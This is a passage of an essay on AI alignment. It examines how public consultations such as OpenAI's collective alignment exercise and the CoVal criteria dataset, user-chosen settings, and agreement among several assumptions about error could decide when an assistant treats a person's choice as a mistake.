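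*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this, because a sizeable group of dissenters can keep a principle out, though a small minority can do so only if the software recognises it as a group. Suppose 1 per cent of each group believe in fasting until they are ill, and everyone else votes for the principle that the AI should discourage such fasting. The principle would score 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, higher than any statement in the experiment.

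OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a similar exercise on the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher or a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

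The participants therefore advised OpenAI, while the Americans in the earlier experiment decided, within limits the researchers set, what one model was trained on. Still, OpenAI says publicly that it adopted some proposals and set others aside, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as open to outside criticism. This partly meets the first two demands, but OpenAI keeps the power to change the document.

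Rankings show which answer people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the reasons behind the rankings in OpenAI's exercise. Participants had rated and written criteria for each prompt, scoring each criterion from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after cleaning. The team also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up study, individual raters preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

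Making criteria compatible can mean dropping some of them. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The short version of the list contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

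### Did anyone ask about mistakes?

Both companies asked people how an AI should behave, but neither asked which human choices a machine should treat as mistakes, and the answers about behaviour don't settle that. Almost everybody wants a helpful assistant, but someone who thinks the smoker has a compulsion and someone who thinks she enjoys smoking will disagree about which assistant is helping her. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

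The organisers also made their own judgments about error. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that seemed unusable, including contradictory ones such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". Whoever wrote that may have been confused, or may have wanted a balanced survey followed by a verdict, as in many newspaper editorials. Removing the request was probably sensible, but it treated a participant's stated wish as a mistake without asking her.

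A British consultation came closer to asking about the standard itself. Between 2010 and 2012 the Office for National Statistics published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they gave a complete picture. Alexandrova considers the effort honest, though not flawless. The office settled the disputes between experts largely by including as many measures as it practically could, from happiness to life expectancy. An assistant can't settle a dispute that way when it has to either hide the cigarettes or leave them in sight.

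A company could still ask the public whether an assistant should go by what people want in the morning or in the evening, but it might get different answers on different days. OpenAI funded several experiments in public consultation, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams found that opinion changed often, even from day to day. The company would then have to decide which day's answer represented the public's real view, much as the designer has to decide which of the smoker's wishes is her real one.

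They would also have to explain the options. Winsberg asks who besides a model's builders could explain its technical choices to a panel of citizens, and how the builders could do so without relying on their own values. An engineer who calls the compulsion model "the one that protects users from themselves" is already influencing the vote. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participation also puts the burden of expressing values on communities, and could make existing inequalities worse where they lack the institutions to organise.

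Alexandrova accepts that her proposal is expensive and may not work, but thinks "it seems wrong not to try." That seems right, as long as nobody claims that consulting people removes the designer's judgment from the system. Consultation exposes that judgment to people who may disagree with it and who sometimes change the result.

### Giving the user the setting

The power to change an assumption is easiest to give to one person at a time. The smoker's assistant could offer her two settings, "keep cigarettes in the house" and "hide them", and obey whichever she picked. But she would probably pick "hide" in the morning and "keep" in the evening. If she can switch at any time, the assistant will serve her evening wish, because she will switch as soon as she wants a cigarette, but if she can switch only before noon, it will serve her morning wish.

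A 24-hour delay would be a compromise. On Monday evening she could arrange to have cigarettes on Tuesday evening, but not that same night. This favours plans over impulses, so she couldn't smoke with an old friend who turned up unexpectedly, even if she would later stand by her reasons for wanting to. The company could let her choose the length of the delay, but her choice might depend on the time of day she made it.

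So even letting her change the setting involves a value judgment about when she may do so. That judgment is far easier to defend than a compulsion rate of 70 per cent, because the company can explain it in one sentence without telling her what she really wants, and she can see what it will do.

### Acting only where the assumptions agree

Alexandrova's second rule suggests a policy that needs less consultation. The designer lists several reasonable assumptions about error, and the system corrects someone only when all of them imply that she has made a mistake. The late-night app would switch off for the 300 users who had planned to stop, regretted staying up and would have enjoyed going to bed more. It would stay on for the other 700.

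The policy prevents a lot of unwelcome interference. Suppose that each assumption flags 80 per cent of the nights on which a user clearly wants the app to stop her, and 20 per cent of the nights on which she clearly doesn't. If three assumptions err independently, the app will interrupt her on only 0.8 per cent (0.2³) of the nights when she would rather carry on. But it will also stop her on only 51 per cent (0.8³) of the nights when she wants it to. With ten assumptions, that falls to 11 per cent. In practice the assumptions would probably often err on the same nights, which would make both effects smaller.

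Many people would accept those odds for a scrolling app, but they would be terrible for a device that watches for a forgetful patient taking her insulin twice. How many assumptions should have to agree therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss a mistake or to correct a choice that wasn't one. Rudner's scientist reasons the same way when he requires stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a belt buckle isn't defective. The designer has to make a value judgment to decide which error is worse.

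Somebody also has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. A tobacco company might ask the designer to include the assumption that whatever people do is what they want. That would imply that nobody ever makes a mistake, so the system would stop correcting anyone, including the shopper who paid £58 for goods costing £48. The designer has good grounds for leaving the assumption out of the shopper's case, since she was trying to pay what she owed, but by leaving it out of the smoker's case the designer takes a side in the dispute that the policy was supposed to avoid.

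The system also has to do something when the assumptions lead to different conclusions. For the 450 users who gave mixed answers, the app stays on, as it would if the designer had decided that they wanted to keep scrolling. The system could ask them instead, but their answers may depend on whether it asks at midnight or at noon. The same problem arises with the smoker who smokes on 80 per cent of evenings, because the two models of her differ on whether she wants to. Her assistant will neither buy cigarettes nor hide them, so she will smoke if there is already a packet in the kitchen.
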